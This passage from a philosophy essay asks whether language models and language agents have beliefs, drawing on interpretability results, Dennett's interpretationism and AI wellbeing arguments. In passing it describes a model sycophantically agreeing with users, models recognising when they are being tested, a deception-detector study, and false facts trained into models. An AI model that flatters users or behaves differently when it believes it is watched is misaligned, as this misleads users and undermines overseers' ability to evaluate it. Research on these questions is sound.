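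The J-space accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, yet it mattered most when the model had to report something or combine several pieces of information. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, models could still classify a text's tone but failed at questions that needed an unstated middle step. This resembles Dennett's distinction between opinions, which people put into words, and other beliefs.

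They tested its role more directly by splitting each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the outside part changed it in 28%. When they swapped the outside part but held the J-space at its original values, the answer changed in 6% of trials. Holding some of the activity fixed shows which part causes the answer to change, as in Inspector Clouseau's case.

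The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it gives poor results in the first third of the layers. Anthropic invited outside comments, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory that inspired the work. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on a model with public weights, and points out that none of this shows whether Claude has experiences.

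The table shows which way each result points:

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues changed single facts and left similar subjects mostly unaffected | Discrete vehicles, weakly |
| Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not predict where edits work | Neither |
| Cohen and colleagues found that edits damage other facts about the same subject | Distributed encoding |
| Truth probes read one direction shared by many statements | Distributed encoding, if they really detect truth |
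| Shai and colleagues read probabilities from activity spread over units and layers | Distributed encoding |
| Slocum and colleagues trained in false facts that affected many tasks | Neither |
| Gurnee and colleagues swapped single concepts and redirected reasoning | Discrete vehicles for concepts, neither for whole beliefs |

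## Ascribing beliefs to language models

Knowing how a language model stores facts is not enough to determine whether it believes them. If Dennett is right, whether it does depends on whether we can predict its behavior better by ascribing beliefs to it than by using other simple descriptions. This test is harder to apply to a chatbot than to Anna, because it is less clear what would have the beliefs.

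### Weights, conversation or character

Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that her flatmate has finished the milk. If something now believes that the milk is finished, it could be the trained weights, which are the same in every conversation. It could also be this particular conversation, or the character the model is playing, which is normally a helpful assistant but could be a different character if Anna asked.

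The computers that run a language model are a poor candidate for the thing that has beliefs. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that a data centre in Vancouver may process one step of a conversation, one in Virginia the next, and one in Texas the step after that. Only a written record carries over between steps. Birch concludes that the lasting companion people seem to be talking to is an illusion.

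Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of one model share all their dispositions, unlike a doctor and the successor who takes over her notes. They admit that this reply doesn't cover cases where a company sends some questions to a smaller model. Their main reply is that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, not where Birch looks for it. They think it is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, so it can survive a change of computer or even of model.

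In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers favours the view that we talk to something tied to a single conversation and its memory. He argues that it has at least quasi-beliefs, meaning that observers can interpret it as having beliefs from its behaviour, whether or not it really has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Dennett would say they are if the interpretation predicts enough of the system's behaviour.

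The compression test can give different answers for different beliefs. "It believes that Paris is the capital of France" predicts the model's answers in almost any conversation, so it describes the weights well. "It believes that the milk is finished" predicts answers only in Anna's conversation. "He believes that the Sun goes round the Earth" predicts what the monk will say, but not how the model will help Anna with her astronomy homework.

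Still, a character can fit a pattern without having a mind. Keeling and Street describe a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Ascribing beliefs to the Queen and the Bard predicts the game far better than studying the players' brains would. But an explanation with two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, is simpler and more robust than one with four, so Keeling and Street deny that the Queen and the Bard have minds. They think a chatbot's character does have a mind, and they reject the idea that the model plays that character as Roberta plays the Queen.

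In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) instructed Google's model Gemini to play various parts, such as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. When they told it to stop roleplaying and describe itself, it almost always said that it was Gemini, which nobody could have predicted from the agent's beliefs alone. But when the instructions said that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. It dropped the claim more readily if they had told it to pretend to be Qwen, which suggests that it was not just following instructions when it insisted that it was Qwen. So we can better predict Gemini's behavior by saying that it knows it is playing a part when told to be the agent, but believes it is Qwen when told that it is Qwen.

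Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, suggest a rule for such cases. A marionette has no beliefs, however complex its behaviour, because the explanation of everything it does includes the puppeteer's thoughts about what it does. By this rule, the secret service agent that Gemini plays has no beliefs if Gemini is thinking about how to play him. If Gemini has no thoughts of its own, the rule leaves open whether he has beliefs.

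### A hundred questions about Burundi

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, discusses a chatbot that says Burundi is south of Rwanda. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the pattern test could apply to it. Researchers write 100 varied yes-or-no questions that bear on where Burundi is. One asks whether a driver going from Rwanda's capital to Burundi's would have the rising sun on her left. "It believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" correctly predicts 90 of the answers. Compared with tossing a coin for each answer, this saves

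100·(1 − H(0.1)) ≈ 53 bits,

less the cost of stating the belief. Picking one proposition out of a million takes 20 bits, which leaves a saving of 33.

A coin is easy to beat, though. Suppose that the same 100 answers also fit the description "it agrees with whatever the user assumes":

| The user's question assumes that Burundi is | Questions | Answers that fit the belief | Answers that agree with the user |
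|---|---|---|---|
| South of Rwanda | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| North of Rwanda | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 96 |

The rival description predicts 96 answers and saves about 76 bits. It may also be shorter, because it covers every topic at once, whereas describing the model's beliefs on 50 topics at 20 bits each would take about 1,000 bits.

The researchers chose their questions badly, because the two descriptions make the same prediction for 90 of them. They should ask more questions from the point of view of someone who thinks Burundi is in the north. They should also ask questions that assume nothing about where Burundi is, for which the rival description makes no prediction. If the model answered 95 out of 100 of these as if Burundi were in the south, ascribing the belief would save about 71 bits and the rival description would save none. The best description might then be that the model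 believes Burundi is in the south but rarely contradicts anyone.

The researchers could also give the model a task instead of asking for its opinion. Suppose a user wrongly claims that Burundi is north of Rwanda, and the model agrees. The user then asks it to write a program that plans a lorry's route from Rwanda to Burundi. If the program sends the lorry south, the model agreed with the user without adopting the belief.

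Another rival description, "it repeats what most texts say", leads to the same predictions about Burundi as ascribing the belief does. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to test the model on facts that appear in no text it has read, such as the news about Anna's milk.

### How steady the answers are

Schwitzgebel has suggested conditions that such tests could check. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he introduces the term "belief\*" for a state that resembles belief but need not involve consciousness. A model has the belief\* that p if it meets these conditions well enough for the purpose at hand:

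- It consistently says p when asked.
- It often says p when p matters to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies p, or claims not to know.
- It draws obvious conclusions from p and its other beliefs\*.
- It does all this fairly stably unless it gets new evidence against p.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel found that the leading models mostly failed to answer consistently. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes said that waffles were better than eggs, sometimes said the opposite, and sometimes refused to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then listed the elements and correctly concluded that it was cobalt. But he thought that models were very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

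These checks were informal, and newer models have replaced both models he tried. The two failures also differ. A model that gives two answers about manganese lacks a stable belief about a plain fact, but many people would also give different answers about waffles on different days.

How well an answer survives pressure seems to depend on how the model learned it, since Slocum and colleagues' false facts held up better after training on documents than when they were put in the model's instructions. But changing an answer is not always a failure, because what the user says may be the only new evidence available to a chatbot that can't look anything up. Researchers could compare the effect of "Are you sure?" with that of "I've just checked a map", which should have more influence on a system that has beliefs.

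Models may also behave differently in tests. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions from a well-known test of honesty and asked it to guess their author's job. It very often guessed AI researcher or engineer, but it seldom did so for instructions that real users had written. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its answers may not show how steady it is in ordinary use.

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's test for belief. They describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad, in which knowing any two helps an observer work out the third. Observers can usually guess that an animal is driven by hunger or fear, so they can infer something about its beliefs from its actions. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. Because a chatbot only talks, observers also can't compare what it says with what it does.

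In one of Smith and colleagues' tests, a user asked Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help him make a weapon. Gemma gave a wrong answer. It may have believed the answer was right, or it may have wanted to mislead him. But it added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan, which would be odd if it wanted to deceive him. The researchers suspect that it "wanted" both to refuse to help and to obey his instruction to reply with a single letter.

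Looking inside a model might help us tell what it believes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a thought log, a running record of the most relevant propositional attitudes in an AI system. He contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who may use only behaviour, with David Lewis's, who may use every physical fact about a person. A thought log would have to record more than which concepts are active, since "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It would also have to show whether a proposition is a belief, a goal or a supposition. The probes and swaps tried so far do only part of this. A working log could show whether a model that agrees with a mistaken user still represents Burundi as being in the south.

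### Is "belief" the right word?

Shanahan urges caution about ascribing beliefs to language models, using an example in which Alice asks her friend Bob and then a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both say Burundi. He thinks Alice may casually say that both of them knew, but that a simple chatbot does not "properly speaking" have beliefs, because the model inside it only predicts which words are likely to come next. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact that those words state. In the same way, knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

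Shanahan claimed that a model's internal mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Truth probes have since provided some evidence that they can be, although probes sometimes detect something other than truth. His other reason is stronger. People can check a claim by looking, asking an expert or arguing it out, but a simple chatbot can't test its words against the world.

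In *Still “Talking About Large Language Models”* (2024), Murray Shanahan explained that he had meant to say only when the word "belief" is appropriate, not what belief really is. He thinks the word originally belongs in situations where, for example, someone asks whether a pot is full and another person goes to look and reports back. The word needs fewer caveats for a model that can take in images, fewer still for one that can fetch web pages or run code, and fewest for one that controls a robot.

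By this standard, many assistants have become more like believers since 2022, because they can now look things up and interpret photographs. It is less clear why the standard should matter for beliefs about Burundi, since Bob may never have been there and relies on what others have said about it, much as the model relies on texts. Shanahan could answer that Bob knows how to find out. Dennett can explain why that matters, since a system that checks its beliefs and acts on the results gives observers far more to predict.

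Schwitzgebel is more willing than Shanahan to extend the word "belief", because he thinks people care about beliefs mainly for how someone will act, feel and reason. Suppose Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but works quite differently inside. If "belief" covered only Trina, people would soon want a word for what the two have in common, and would use it more than "belief".

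Because Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes feelings, a system with no conscious experience would be at best an in-between case. He expects people to call robots believers anyway. If somebody moves the pills while a nursing robot is out of the room, and the robot returns to the drawer where it left them, it will be natural to say that the robot thinks they are still there, and hard to keep qualifying "thinks" with an asterisk. Schwitzgebel admits that the meaning of "belief" would then have changed. His prediction is plausible, but it does not show that such a robot has beliefs in today's sense.

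### Marion Starlight

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue more directly that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the opposite view, which they call bibliotechnism. It compares language models to libraries and photocopiers, which pass on what people have written without thinking anything themselves. A photocopied sentence about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because its original author was writing about him. They think bibliotechnism can also explain most of the new sentences that models write, since models get both their words and the ways of combining them intelligibly from human texts.

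New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a name for them, and state true facts using that name. GPT-4 described a "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Reign of Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever used it for him. The hypothesis that GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre would explain what it wrote and predict how it would answer further questions.

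A defender of bibliotechnism could say that the name gets its reference instead from the intentions of people, such as the model's designers or the user. Lederman and Mahowald reply that designers could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and that a random process could have produced the user's request. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre in both cases. They consider an appeal to the reader's intentions more promising. But a reader could also understand the same words if the wind had blown them into sand, and Lederman and Mahowald think the words would mean nothing in that case.

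The description of Marion also largely fits Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day. If GPT-4 had Robespierre in mind, it should say that Marion was born in Arras, not in Saint-Just's birthplace, Decize. Researchers could also rerun the conversation many times from the end of the description. If Marion was Robespierre in some runs and Saint-Just in others, GPT-4 had probably not settled on either when it wrote the description.

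Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reverse the argument. They say that a model's words have literal meaning only if the right intentions lie behind them, that models can't plausibly have such intentions, and that the words are therefore meaningless. The dispute is partly about whether it is more obvious that "Marion Starlight" refers to someone or that GPT-4 intends nothing. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a middle position, arguing that a model's outputs can be meaningful and true even though its names are not linked to the chains of communication through which people pass names on.

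Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion also depends on interpretationism, which they do not try to prove. They say only that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs. Suppose someone thinks interpretationism has a 30% chance of being true, and that if it is true, the Marion case raises the chance that GPT-4 has beliefs from 50% to 80%. If nothing else changes, her overall confidence should rise by 0.3 × 30, or 9 percentage points.

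### Agents that keep notes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent, but they argue that language agents do. In a language agent, a program gives a language model a written memory and lets it make plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5. Each inhabitant had a file of observations and goals in English. The program used the model to judge which memories were important and relevant, draw general conclusions from them, and plan the day. One inhabitant started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Without that goal, its many conversations would have had little in common.

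Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then go through the main theories of belief and desire:

| Theory | Do language agents have beliefs and desires? |
|---|---|
| Dispositionalism that leaves out feelings | Yes |
| Interpretationism | Yes |
| Dispositionalism that includes feelings | Borderline, unless they are conscious |
| Representationalism | Yes, as sentences in the memory file |
| Psychofunctionalism, which defines beliefs by their role in human psychology | Perhaps not |

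Of these theories, representationalism usually requires the most of a believer's internal states, yet Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents satisfy even Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, with English as the language. Each belief would also have a separate vehicle, since anyone could open the file and delete one sentence. In this respect, language agents may fit Fodor's theory better than people do.

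But a sentence in a file is a belief only if it guides the agent, which depends on whether the program retrieves it and what the model does with it. Anna's diary, for example, may say that there is milk in the fridge long after she has learned otherwise. Even if the model reads the sentence, it may not stick to it under pressure, as with the false facts in instructions. Deleting the sentence may not remove the belief, because the agent may already have written conclusions from it elsewhere in the file. Much of what the agent knows, such as what a party is, exists only in the model's weights and not in the file.

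For those weights, a representationalist needs a different argument. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. They address separately whether a model has dispositions to act.

### Belief and wellbeing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also argue that language agents may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. This argument relies little on belief alone. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, an agent needs desires. If it consists in pleasure, whether language agents can have wellbeing depends on what pleasure is. They probably lack pleasure if it is a distinctive feeling, but may be capable of it if it consists in desiring one's own experiences or in being pleased that something is so.

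Belief comes closest to mattering by itself on objective list theories, which say that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Knowledge is often on the list, and a reliable system that has beliefs may well have knowledge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that anything capable of having even one such good can have wellbeing. Oddly, this implies that a system that knew a million facts and wanted nothing would be slightly better off for learning one more. Some people will conclude that knowledge is good only for those who also want or feel something.

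Many people will object that nothing can go well or badly for a system without conscious experience. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask them to imagine a being that acts exactly like a human but experiences nothing, and then to suppose that it gains one unchanging experience, of a plain white visual field. It would be strange if its satisfied desires began to matter because of this. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that any experience at all is enough for desires to matter, but it is less effective against someone who thinks that a desire matters only if satisfying it changes how life feels.

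Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the chance that some AI systems have wellbeing is high enough to call for extreme caution, though they do not claim to have proved that any do. They also think it would be wrong to make an AI system worse off without a compensating benefit. The other arguments about machine belief provide less support for this advice. Keeling and Street take no position on whether characters are conscious, and Schwitzgebel designed belief\* to leave the question open.

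A machine's beliefs could matter a great deal to people. Chalmers points out that an AI system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has a war as its goal.
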